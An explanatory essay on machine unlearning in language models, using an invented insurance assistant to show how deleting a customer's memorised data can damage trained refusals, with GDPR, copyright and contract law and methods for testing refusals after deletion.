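# Deleting private facts from language models while keeping their refusals

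## How a model comes to hold private facts and refusals about them

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove data from a model after training. A person may demand that their records be removed, and the model's operator must then make it behave as though it had never been trained on them. Early papers worked with clustering and image classification. Language models add a difficulty because developers usually train them in several stages, and a later stage teaches them what to refuse. If some of those refusals concern the people whose data must be removed, deleting the data can damage the refusals.

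In an invented example, an insurance company wants an assistant for its claims staff. It starts with a general language model and trains it on public skills, such as reading a policy and drafting a letter. It then trains the model on customer records, so that staff can ask about a file without opening it. One customer is Ana Keller, whose file contains her address, her policy number and a claim for back surgery. Before opening the assistant to the public, the company trains the model a third time, to refuse questions about Keller and the other customers. A year later, Keller changes insurer and demands that the company delete her data.

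A company can quickly delete a customer's row from its database, but its assistant may still be able to produce her address. The assistant has also been trained to refuse to discuss her. The company has good reason to keep that refusal, because strangers may keep asking about her, and a model that has lost her real address can still make one up or speculate about her health.

People who train models do receive such requests. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reproduces an email from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million participants, telling researchers that some participants no longer wanted their data used. By then researchers had trained thousands of classifiers on the records. Deleting the data from the database does not fully meet such a request, because a model may have memorised the information during training, and its developers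 or even its users might reconstruct it (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*).

### Why there is no row to erase

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The function's weights determine those probabilities. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* describes weights as the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion weights.

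Training sets the weights by repeated small corrections. In the basic procedure that Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) describe in *Machine Unlearning*, the weights start at random values. The algorithm draws an example, compares the model's prediction with the right answer, and computes a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. It then works out the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Every weight w moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

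w_new = w_old − η × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small constant that sets the size of the step.

Suppose Keller's record contains the sentence "Ana Keller lives at 14 Mill Lane". Given the first four words, an untrained assistant spreads its probability over thousands of plausible continuations, so the loss on this sentence is high. One training step makes "14 Mill Lane" slightly more likely by changing a great many weights by tiny amounts. After enough repetitions, the model completes the sentence correctly. The model stores the address as small changes across many weights rather than as a piece of text, and it uses those same weights to complete sentences about other customers, other streets and subjects unrelated to insurance.

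Some learning methods, such as the nearest-neighbour methods that Ginart and colleagues mention, store their training examples and consult them for every prediction, so deleting an example from storage deletes it from the model. For linear models, explicit formulas undo the influence of a single data point.

Deep neural networks, including language models, offer no such shortcut. Bourtoule and colleagues give several reasons. Nobody has an efficient way to measure how one training example changed the weights, and examples come up in random order during training. The reason that matters most for Keller is that training is incremental. Each correction starts from the weights left by the earlier ones, so every correction after her record depends on it in some way. Even if an engineer had logged the exact shift her record caused and subtracted it, its effect on every later correction would remain.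 Barez and colleagues add that knowledge inside these models is entangled, which makes it hard to predict what else will change when something is removed.

### Skills, memory, safety

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. The procedure is the one above, except that the starting weights already encode a great deal. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at some moment. With θ (theta) standing for the whole list of weights, the company's three rounds of fine-tuning produce three checkpoints:

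θ_A → θ_AM → θ_AMS

The letters in a model's name list its training phases in order. A is the skill phase, M is the memory phase, in which the model learns the private facts, and S is the safety phase, in which it learns what to refuse. The last checkpoint, θ_AMS, is the shipped model, which customers and strangers talk to. A fourth model, the safety-only model θ_AS, is one the company never made. It would have resulted from skipping the memory phase and running the same safety phase directly on θ_A.

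| Model | Phases behind it | Keller's file | Trained refusal about Keller |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ_A | skills | absent | absent |
| θ_AM | skills, memory | present | absent |
| θ_AMS (shipped) | skills, memory, safety | present | present |
| θ_AS (safety-only) | skills, safety | absent | present |

Restoring the saved checkpoint θ_A removes the file, but it also removes the refusal and everything else the model learned in the safety phase.

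Refusal training, in its simplest form, is fine-tuning on pairs of a request and a reply that declines it. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) took unsafe questions from an existing test collection and had GPT-4o write replies that all opened with "Sorry, I cannot assist you" and then gave a brief explanation. They trained on about 4,500 such pairs, using each pair twice. The insurance company's training set would include questions about Keller by name, which would produce an entity-tied refusal, meaning one attached to a particular person, customer or project.

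Refusal training makes a model more likely to refuse when asked for a person's address and less likely to give it, but the training need not remove the address from the weights. The refusal is encoded across the model's weights, as the address is, rather than in a separate filter, and the two may share many of the same weights.

*LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of additional numbers in each layer. These numbers might seem to be a detachable part where the company could have put the customer records and avoided the trouble. For a given grid of weights, LoRA learns a correction that is the product of two thin grids, one tall and one wide. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid has about 16.8 million entries, but a correction of rank 8 needs only 65,536 trainable numbers. On GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters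 by a factor of up to 10,000 compared with full fine-tuning, which is why it appeals to companies that want to adapt a large model cheaply.

An engineer can remove the correction as long as it stays in its own file. But *BaLoRA* (2026), a recent variant, describes the usual practice at deployment, which is to add the adapter into the original weights (W + correction) so that it takes no extra computation to run. The merged weights no longer show which part came from the adapter. Keeping the file separate does not solve everything either. If the safety phase ran with the memory adapter attached, the model learned its refusals while it had the records, and removing the adapter leaves those refusals in a model they were not trained for.

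### The standard for a successful deletion

The safety-only model θ_AS has no trace of Keller's file and has had its full safety training, so it is the natural standard for judging a deletion. The edited model should behave as θ_AS would.

The idea is older than language-model assistants. Ginart and colleagues defined deletion in 2019 by comparison with a model trained from scratch on everything except the deleted item. After an exact deletion, they wrote, the model should be as if the item "had never been seen in the first place". Because training is partly random, two runs on identical data give different weights, so they compared distributions: the models that come out of deletion must be statistically the same as the models that come out of retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues adopted an equivalent definition, and *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) still uses it. With D for the full training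 data and F for the forget set, meaning the data to remove, it reads:

distribution of unlearn(train(D), F) = distribution of train(D without F)

Retraining meets this definition automatically, but it is slow and expensive for large models. The field exists mostly because people want the same result faster and for less money.

A method can satisfy this definition perfectly and still expose the data that remains. Ginart and colleagues observe that an operation that printed the whole remaining dataset unencrypted could count as valid deletion, though nobody would call it private. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows that, for some tasks, if perfect retraining satisfies a definition of unlearning, then any method that meets that definition lets an attacker who controls a few participants reconstruct essentially all the training data. Equivalence to retraining would therefore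 give Keller what she asked for, but it would not guarantee the privacy of the customers who stayed.

Staged training creates a further problem. Yu and colleagues argue that the retraining ideal treats a model's behaviour as depending only on which data it was trained on. That suits a model trained on one well-mixed dataset, but a model trained in stages also depends on their order. The instruction "retrain without Keller's data" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which stages to run and in what order. θ_AS supplies these details by starting from θ_A and repeating the original safety phase, with the same examples in the same order and the same settings and random seeds.

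Strictly, θ_AS is the right standard only if the insurance company must delete everything from the memory phase. If the company must delete only Keller's data, the standard is a model trained on the other customers' data in the memory phase and then put through the same safety phase. The reasoning is the same in both cases, and θ_AS is simpler to write down. The safety examples also mention Keller, so even θ_AS was trained on her name. Whether her deletion demand covers those examples depends on the company's legal duties and on what the examples contain.

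### Why the order of training matters

Every correction during training depends on the model's weights at that moment, and the safety phase, which taught the refusals, began from weights that already encoded the facts. This makes it less likely that the company can remove the facts and leave the refusals unchanged.

On the first safety example about Keller's address, θ_AM gives high probability to "14 Mill Lane", and the correction has to lower the probability of that answer. θ_A would have offered a vague guess, so the same example produces a different loss and gradient. After thousands of steps, the two runs have arrived at different weights. Along the way, the safety phase may have changed how the model stores the address. It may also have built on what the model learned in the memory phase. If that phase had taught the model to recognize Keller as a customer, the easiest way to learn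 the refusal could be to tie it to that recognition, and a deletion that removed the recognition would also remove the trigger for the refusal. How often this happens is an empirical question, but nothing in ordinary training prevents it. Because the safety updates depend on the weights they start from, subtracting the original memory update, θ_AM − θ_A, from the shipped model need not give θ_AS.

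Yu and colleagues tested how much the order of training matters. They fine-tuned five base models, ranging from roughly 1 to 14 billion weights, on the same four datasets: general instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics, and refusals. They changed only the position of the refusal set, from first to last. They then applied the same unlearning procedures to every model, using only gradients computed on the forget set, which is called local unlearning. The forget set was the refusals, so the experiment reversed Keller's case by removing refusals and keeping facts.

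The results varied widely with the training order. On Llama 3.1 8B, one pass of the simplest method lowered the average log-probability of the refusing replies by 14.9 when the refusals had come first in training and by 2.9 when they had come last. The two middle positions gave 7.2 and 8.2, so the drop did not shrink steadily as the refusals came later. Recently learned material was usually the slowest to unlearn. Unlearning also reduced accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems, by amounts that differed by more than 20 per cent between orders. On two of the base models, versions with almost identical predictions before unlearning still diverged once it began, so inspecting a finished model's predictions may not show how it will respond to unlearning.

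Yu and colleagues also prove a version of this for a simple linear model with more parameters than the data can determine. The weights of such a model can change in many directions with almost no effect on its predictions, so two models trained on the same data in different orders can end up with different weights. Local unlearning then amplifies this difference exponentially with the number of steps, and at most one of the two models can end up close to the retrained one. The proof does not cover deep networks, and neither it nor the experiments apply to methods that also use the data to be kept or that change the original training to prepare for deletion. Within those limits, the evidence is strong that a procedure that ignores a model's training history cannot guarantee meeting the retraining standard.

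### Two ways to fail

A deletion can fail to produce θ_AS in two ways. The fact can survive, so that some phrasing of a question or further training recovers the address, 14 Mill Lane. Or the refusal can be lost, so that the model no longer has the address but answers questions about Keller freely, invents a medical history for her, or answers questions about other customers that it used to refuse.

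Each failure needs its own test, because a model can pass one test and completely fail the other. An edit that scrambled the weights would remove the address but leave no working refusal. The shipped model, θ_AMS, passes a refusal test before anything has been deleted. When asked where Keller lives, it declines to answer, just as θ_AS would, although her address is still in its weights. If the company checks the edited model only by asking that question, it can't tell from a refusal whether the address was deleted.

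## Establishing what must be deleted

Ana Keller may send the insurance company a one-sentence demand, "Please delete all the data you hold about me." To act on it, an engineer also needs to know which facts to remove, which saved models and other copies contain them, the deadline for removing them, and which records the company must keep. The answers depend on the source of the duty to delete, because a privacy statute, a court order, a licence and a confidentiality clause cover different things.

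Some rules apply to what a model contains or what people can get out of it, while others apply to how the developer made it. Unlearning can change a model's contents, but not the fact that the developer trained it on a disputed file. To get a model without that history, the developer has to retrain without the file, starting from a checkpoint saved before any training on it.

### The right to erasure

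In the European Union, Keller's demand rests on Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It lets people require a controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to erase data about them. The right applies on any of six grounds:

- the controller no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected them;
- the person has withdrawn consent, and the controller has no other legal basis;
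- the person has successfully objected to the processing;
- the controller processed the data unlawfully;
- another law requires erasure;
- an online service collected the data from a minor on the basis of consent.

A controller can refuse for reasons of free expression, a legal obligation or public task, public health, archiving and research, or legal claims.

Keller's strongest ground is the first, because she has changed insurer. The company can probably plead exceptions. Tax or insurance law may require it to keep claim records for some years, and it may need the surgery file if she later disputes a payment. But an exception applies only as far as the company needs the data for that exception's purpose. A claim file in a locked archive satisfies a duty to keep records, so the company doesn't need a second copy in a chatbot's weights to comply. It will therefore struggle to argue that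 the exception covers the model.

An insurer with no legal duty to retain data may have no exception to the duty to erase it. Malta's data protection authority ordered a vehicle insurer to erase the data of someone who had only asked for a quotation, because no legislation required the insurer to keep it. The case appears in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities.

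The company must erase the data "without undue delay" and answer Keller within a month. It can take up to two more months if the request is complex or if it has many requests, but it must tell her about the extension within the first month.

For the 2026 report, 32 authorities examined how organisations handle such requests, and 764 of the 7,943 organisations they contacted answered their questionnaire. Nine authorities opened formal investigations or continued existing ones, and the other 23 began with fact-finding. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". These figures describe only the organisations that replied, and each authority chose which ones to contact.

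Several of the mistakes described in the main report have close parallels in Keller's case, although the report has no findings about AI models and does not discuss weights, fine-tuning or unlearning. Some controllers treated closing an online account as erasure while keeping the person's data in internal systems. Many excluded back-ups from erasure by default and gave no reason. Others partially masked the data or replaced names with codes, which does not meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion. An insurer that deletes Keller's database row but leaves θ_AM on a server has made the back-up mistake, because a colleague who loads that checkpoint brings her address back. When an organisation cannot safely edit its back-ups, the EDPB expects it to keep track of erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores.

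### Whether weights contain personal data

Article 17 covers the model if its weights contain Keller's address as personal data. Otherwise, it covers only the database, the training file and the conversations in which the address appears. European regulators took opposing positions in 2024 on whether model weights contain personal data.

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (HmbBfDI), the authority for one German city-state, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a language model stores no personal data. Software splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training adjusts the numbers that make "ller" likely to follow "Mü". None of these tokens identifies anyone. The authority concluded that tokens and the relations between them differ from IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers,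 which the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, because each of those points to a particular person or to something that person owns. On this view, a person cannot request erasure from the model itself, but can request it for the inputs and outputs of the system around it.

Researchers have extracted training text from language models, but HmbBfDI argued that a match between a model's output and its training data may be a coincidence. It also argued that an attack takes expertise and money, that the attacker needs the original training data to confirm the result, and that German criminal law may forbid the attack. Effort and legality matter because, under the Court's case law, a means of identifying someone counts only if it is lawful and does not take disproportionate effort.

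The Irish authority put the question to the EDPB, which answered in December 2024. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters as mathematical objects, and information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. The EDPB would treat a model as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that somebody extracts their data directly from the model or obtains it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment has to cover all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including direct access to the weights.

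The EDPB gives examples of models that can't pass this test, including any model designed to answer questions about a specific person using personal data from its training. The claims assistant after its memory phase, θ_AM, fits that description because the company built it to answer staff questions about customers' files. It is less clear whether the shipped model, θ_AMS, passes, because its refusals make a stranger less likely to get the address by asking. But the EDPB observes that measures applied to a model's outputs may do nothing to stop someone who has the model itself from extracting the data directly.

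The regulators disagree partly because they had different models in mind. Hamburg was thinking mainly of general-purpose models whose training data outsiders cannot see, and it examined the fragments of a name one at a time. Its argument is weaker in Keller's case. Even in an ordinary text file, she is identified by the order of the letters rather than by any single letter, and a model that correctly completes "Ana Keller lives at" has preserved that order. The point about effort is also weaker here, because a claims handler can get the address from θ_AM by asking for it, and the company can check the answer against its own records. For a model fine-tuned on customer files, the EDPB has the better argument. Even Hamburg requires an organisation that fine-tunes on personal data to have a legal basis and to ensure that people can exercise their rights, although in its view those rights do not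 extend to the finished model.

National authorities should take "utmost account" of the EDPB's opinion, but they still decide each case. Lölfing, in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in the opinion, and expects the authorities to diverge. German regulators already differ in emphasis. The federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), stated in a July 2025 press release that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. In 2023, by contrast, Denmark's authority had taken a view close to Hamburg's.

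California's Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act so that personal information under the Act can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. If Keller lived in California, her request could therefore cover a model that can produce her address, whatever form the address takes inside it. A business has 45 days to respond and can extend the deadline once by another 45. An insurer would still have to check the Act's exemptions for financial and medical data that other statutes govern.

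### Whether unlearning or blocking counts as erasure

The insurance company might edit the shipped model until it no longer produces the address, or add a filter that strips the address from every answer. Neither the EDPB's opinion nor Hamburg's paper accepts either step as erasure under Article 17.

The EDPB does mention both, but as safeguards for a company that relies on its "legitimate interest" as the legal basis for using data. Such a company must weigh its interest against those of the people concerned, and safeguards can improve the balance. The EDPB's examples include a channel for people to report that a model has reproduced their data, so that the company can assess unlearning techniques, as well as output filters and post-training techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data". The EDPB warns against confusing such safeguards with what the GDPR requires in any case.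 A filter may therefore help the company justify running the assistant, but that would not show that the company has done what Keller asked.

Hamburg's reasoning gives more support to filters, because Hamburg holds that Keller's right covers only the system's inputs and outputs. Even so, it recommends filters as protection against extraction, not as a way to fulfil an erasure request.

The company could defend unlearning more easily than filtering. If it could show that nobody can recover Keller's data from the edited model by any reasonably likely means, it could argue under the EDPB's test that the model no longer contains them. That argument is untested in these documents, and the EDPB wrote the test for whole models rather than for one person's records. If an authority cannot confirm from the company's documentation that the measures against identification worked, it can also find that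 the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

If the company never had a legal basis for training on the records, an authority can impose a fine, restrict the processing or order the company to erase the part of the dataset it used unlawfully. If partial erasure is impossible, the authority can order erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both. It must keep the order proportionate, and it may consider the risks to the people concerned, the gravity of the breach, the cost and feasibility of the remedy, and whether retraining would correct the breach. It can also act without a request from Keller.

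The law on blocking may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. One would cover sensitive data, such as health records, that ends up in a training set or model even though the developer took steps to keep it out. The developer would have to remove the data or, if that took disproportionate effort, prevent it from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. Blocking would then be a lawful fallback for such data, but not for Keller's back surgery, which the insurer deliberately included in its training set. The European Parliament and the Council may amend the proposal, and it has no force until they adopt it, so the company has to follow the law in force when her request arrives.

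### Orders based on how a model was made

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models without first establishing that the weights contained anybody's data. Such orders take away what a company gained from data it should not have had. In 2021, the FTC ordered Everalbum, the developer of a photo-storage app, to delete photos it had kept from users who deactivated their accounts, along with the face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

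If the insurance company had obtained its customer records unlawfully, an order of this kind would probably cover θ_AM, θ_AMS and every adapter made in the memory phase. Unlearning would be a doubtful defence even if it worked perfectly, because the edited model would still derive from the unlawful data. The company would be in a much stronger position if it went back to θ_A and reran the safety phase.

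### Memorised text and copyright

Unlike Keller's address, some texts used in the memory phase may be protected by copyright. Suppose the insurer also trained its assistant on a publisher's repair manual, under a licence that has since expired. Whether the model now holds a copy of the manual is similar to a question on which courts in Munich and London reached different conclusions in November 2025.

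GEMA, a German music rights organisation, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court I found infringement. The court held that memorising the lyrics in the model and delivering them to a user were each acts of reproduction (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). Copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them by computer. The court accepted that the exception covered preparing the training data, but not training the model.

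To establish memorisation, the court compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's output, according to Mondaq's *AI And Copyright*. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on any infrastructure in Germany, according to the summary in *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

OpenAI cannot easily comply with the order on storage. The court acknowledged that a developer cannot readily remove training data from a model, but left the provider with the duty to prevent further infringement. The law firm Bird & Bird suggests in *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* that compliance may require a mix of internal guidelines, output filters, licences and retraining of later versions. Filters would stop the lyrics from reaching users, but by the court's reasoning the weights would still contain a copy. The case summary lists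 the dispute as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court, so the ruling is not final.

Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on pictures from Getty's library. Getty dropped its claim about copying during training because the evidence indicated that the training took place on servers outside the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about the images the model produces. Getty said this was because Stability agreed to block the prompts at issue, but Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* says this was probably not the main reason. The remaining copyright claim was that the model was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that an "article" under the statute could be intangible. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it does not store or reproduce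 Getty's works, as Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* reports.

The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Munich court considered lyrics that the model had reproduced almost word for word. Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its pictures, according to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. It argued that the model infringed because training its weights would have been infringement had it happened in the UK. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this claim, according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, and Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still describes the appeal as current.

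The repair manual is closer to the song lyrics than to Getty's pictures, because the model may see the same passages several times during fine-tuning and the company can test whether the assistant recites them. Under the Munich ruling, any passage it can recite is a copy that the company no longer has a licence to hold. If Getty wins its appeal, English law could also cover a model that recites nothing. In that case, unlearning the manual might not be enough, but retraining the model without it would be.

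### Licences, client contracts and trade secrets

A contract can impose a wider or narrower duty to delete than privacy or copyright law. Confidentiality agreements often require the recipient to return or destroy the other side's information, including all copies, when the contract ends, and some also cover extracts and derived materials. Whether a fine-tuned model falls under "copies" or "derived materials" depends on the wording, and people who drafted agreements before companies trained models on client files probably didn't consider the question.

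Contract partners, unlike a regulator, can also agree on what will count as compliance. A client might accept an output filter and a promise to leave its files out of the next model. The company should get such an agreement in writing before it starts editing weights, since the client may care more about when the company complies than how.

Trade secret law applies when someone unlawfully obtains, uses or discloses confidential business information. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, a court can order the destruction of an electronic file "containing or embodying" the secret. If a model had been trained on a secret pricing formula, the parties would probably dispute whether its weights contain the formula, as Hamburg and the EDPB have disputed whether weights contain personal data.

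### From a demand to a list

Some organisations that the authorities examined in 2025 keep a "data deletion matrix", which lists the legal basis and retention period for each type of data. An insurer with a fine-tuned assistant also needs a column listing the models that hold each fact.

The engineer fills in that column by tracing which models and files derive from the customer records. θ_A predates the records, so the engineer leaves it out. The column includes θ_AM and θ_AMS, checkpoints saved during the memory phase, compressed versions, copies at hosting firms, and any model trained on the assistant's answers. If the company used LoRA, it also includes the adapter file from the memory phase. The memory update Δ_M = θ_AM − θ_A must be included too, because anyone who has θ_A can add the update to it and recover θ_AM in full.

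In the table below, Keller's request arrives on 2 March. The repair manual's licence ended on 31 January. The memory phase also used a pricing formula from a reinsurer whose contract ends on 30 June. "Memory models" means θ_AM, θ_AMS, Δ_M, the memory adapter and everything derived from them.

| Fact or text | Legal ground | Where it is | Deadline | What the company may keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
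| Keller's address and policy number | Article 17: no longer needed | Database, training file, back-ups, memory models | Reply by 2 April, or by 2 June if validly extended | Archived policy records that the law requires |
| Her back-surgery claim | Article 17: no longer needed; also withdrawn consent, if consent was the basis | As above, plus the claims archive | As above | Archived claim file, for as long as a retention duty or legal claim requires |
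| Staff conversations that mention her | Article 17: no longer needed | Chat logs, test results | As above | A short record of her request and of the deletion |
| Refusal examples that name her | Article 17, depending on purpose and legal basis | Safety training set, θ_AMS | As above | Possibly her name, if a separate legal basis supports it |
| Repair manual | Expired licence, copyright | Training file, memory models | 31 January, unless the licence allows longer | Whatever the licence allows after expiry |
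| Reinsurer's formula | Confidentiality clause; trade secret law if misused | Training file, memory models | 30 June, or as the contract states | Whatever the contract allows |

Under the entries for Keller's claim, the company can keep her surgery record in the archive while removing it from the assistant. A request form with a single box for "delete" or "refuse" couldn't record both decisions, and staff could keep the record everywhere because the law requires it in the archive.

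Removal of the manual is already overdue. If the company plans to retrain the model, it could save money by removing the manual, Keller's records and the formula in one run, but a single run in June would miss both of the earlier dates. The publisher can agree to wait. Keller's deadline can be extended only if the complexity or number of requests justifies it, and saving on computing costs is a poor reason by itself.

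θ_AM needs a date of its own. Some deletion methods compare it with θ_A to work out what the memory phase changed, so an engineer who destroys it on the first day may lose the means of repairing the shipped model. Yet it is also the copy that gives up Keller's address most readily. The company can take it out of use and limit access to the people doing the deletion, then destroy it, together with Δ_M, as soon as the edited model has passed its tests.

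## Specifying which refusals must survive

The company plans to destroy θ_AM once the edited model has passed its tests, so it must decide beforehand what the model should still refuse. The list of facts to delete does not specify this. The company wants the assistant to keep refusing both questions about named customers and harmful requests in general, and to keep answering ordinary questions.

| Behaviour to protect | Example request | Reply to keep | Sign of damage |
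|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-tied refusals | "Where does Ana Keller live?" | A refusal | The model gives or invents an address |
| General refusals | "Write me a fake invoice for back surgery" | A refusal | The model writes the invoice |
| Willingness to answer harmless requests | "What documents do I need for a back-surgery claim?" | A list of documents | The model refuses |

### Why each behaviour needs its own test set

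A single pooled score would hide damage to the smallest group. If 20 of 1,000 test questions concern Keller, a model that answers all 20 when it should refuse, and handles everything else correctly, still scores 98 per cent.

The set about named customers should also cover people whose data the company is keeping. *PrivUn* (2026) reports that when an unlearning method targeted some private data, models also forgot other private data, and refusals might be lost in the same way.

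The company should divide general refusals by subject. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) deliberately removed a small Mistral model's refusals about cybersecurity and scored its refusals in six other areas. Refusals in the area they labelled "safety" fell from 94 to 64 per cent, while refusals on privacy stayed at 28 per cent. The model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by only 0.3 points, so that test would not have revealed the damage. The company should also score the shipped model before editing it, because a refusal rate as low as 28 per cent after editing is no evidence of harm if the rate was the same before.

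An edited model could pass both refusal tests by refusing everything. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) pushed models towards refusal by changing their activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They tried 11 versions of this change, each derived from a different kind of refusal, and every version increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Their test set had 200 prompts in four equal groups: harmful requests the original model refused, harmful requests it answered, harmless requests it refused and harmless requests it answered. A set built this way detects new refusals as well as lost ones.

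Some of the harmless requests should be about subjects close to the deleted material. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a test of 400 questions on such subjects, each asked in ten wordings. The edited model refused, or repeated fragments of a refusal, in 4.2 per cent of its 4,000 answers. The rate was 0.5 per cent for questions about space missions but 9.0 per cent for questions close to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. For Keller, the closest harmless questions would be about back-surgery claims, Mill Lane and public figures who share her surname.

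*Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (Sweeney, 2026), a single-author preprint from the company Sideplane AI, reports the experiment closest to Keller's case. The experiment used synthetic secrets and small models. Each trial had 64 secrets, 128 general refusal prompts and separate refusal prompts about the entities tied to the secrets. Sweeney also checked that the model's loss on public-skill examples had not risen much. That check would catch a model that could no longer draft a letter, but it could miss a new refusal to discuss claims like Keller's.

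Standard checks for privacy deletion may not cover refusals. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists efficacy, completeness and robustness as the priorities. These concern whether the data is gone, so a company that checked only these could damage its model's refusals without noticing.

### Why refusals matter after deletion

Keller's claim file may stay in the company's archive, which the company might later let the assistant search. A user could also paste in a stolen letter and ask the assistant to summarise Keller's medical history. In both cases the model would get the facts from its input, and only a refusal would keep it from passing them on.

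The deletion may also be partial. In *PrivUn*, an active attack had a recovery rate of 53.1 per cent on the private data that one common unlearning method had targeted. *ShadowBench* (2026) used Elon Musk as its main test case. One pass of unlearning sharply reduced the overlap in wording between the model's answers and the original ones, but the model could still tell from indirect clues that a question was about Musk. A refusal makes the remaining facts harder to get by asking, though it does not delete them.

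Even after a complete deletion, the model can invent details about Keller. An answer that shares few words with the true one may be a proper abstention or a fluent invention, as *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) points out for models that handle images as well as text. An unlearning method can encourage abstention by training the model to prefer a chosen reply over the deleted answer. According to *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), this discourages invented answers.

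### Refusal margin and refusal closure

Sweeney measures refusals by comparing the probabilities of two prepared answers to the same request, one that refuses and one that complies. For a model with weights θ, the refusal margin is

m(θ) = log p_θ(refusing answer | request) − log p_θ(complying answer | request)

A margin of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, and a negative margin means the complying answer is more likely. With natural logarithms, a margin of 2.0 means the refusing answer is about 7.4 times as likely as the complying one.

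Refusal closure rescales the margin so that the shipped model scores 0 and the safety-only model scores 1:

closure(θ) = (m(θ) − m(θ_AMS)) / (m(θ_AS) − m(θ_AMS))

Suppose the shipped model has an average margin of 2.0 and the safety-only model has 2.5. An edit with a margin of 2.4 has a closure of (2.4 − 2.0) / (2.5 − 2.0) = 0.8, so it has covered four fifths of the distance to the standard. An edit with a margin of −18 has a closure of (−18 − 2.0) / 0.5 = −40.

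The second edit is very bad, because the complying answer is now about 66 million times as likely as the refusing one. But the size of the −40 depends heavily on the denominator, the 0.5 gap between the two reference models. The table keeps the edits the same and changes only the safety-only model's margin.

| Model | Margin | Closure if θ_AS has margin 4.0 | Closure if θ_AS has margin 2.5 | Closure if θ_AS has margin 2.1 |
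|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped model | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good edit | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Bad edit | −18 | −10 | −40 | −200 |

Sweeney reports closures between −15 and −55 for one common unlearning method in his main comparisons. The margin therefore fell below the shipped model's, but readers can't tell how far without the two reference margins. A model with negative closure may still prefer to refuse. In the original example, an edit with a margin of 1.0 has a closure of −2, but the refusing answer is still 2.7 times as likely as the complying one. If the safety-only model has a lower margin than the shipped model, the denominator is negative and closure rises as refusals weaken. The company should report the raw margins alongside closure, separately for each test set.

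The margin compares the probabilities of two prepared answers, so it doesn't measure how often the model refuses in generated text. Suppose the prepared refusal has a probability of 0.74 per cent and the prepared complying answer has 0.1 per cent. The margin is 2.0, but more than 99 per cent of the probability belongs to other replies, which may be refusals in different words or invented addresses. If the complying answer contains "14 Mill Lane", deleting the address makes that answer less likely and raises the margin, even if the model is no more likely to refuse. An average margin can also be high when the complying answer is more likely than the refusal for some requests. For example, 99 requests with a margin of 3.0 and one with a margin of −5.0 average 2.92.

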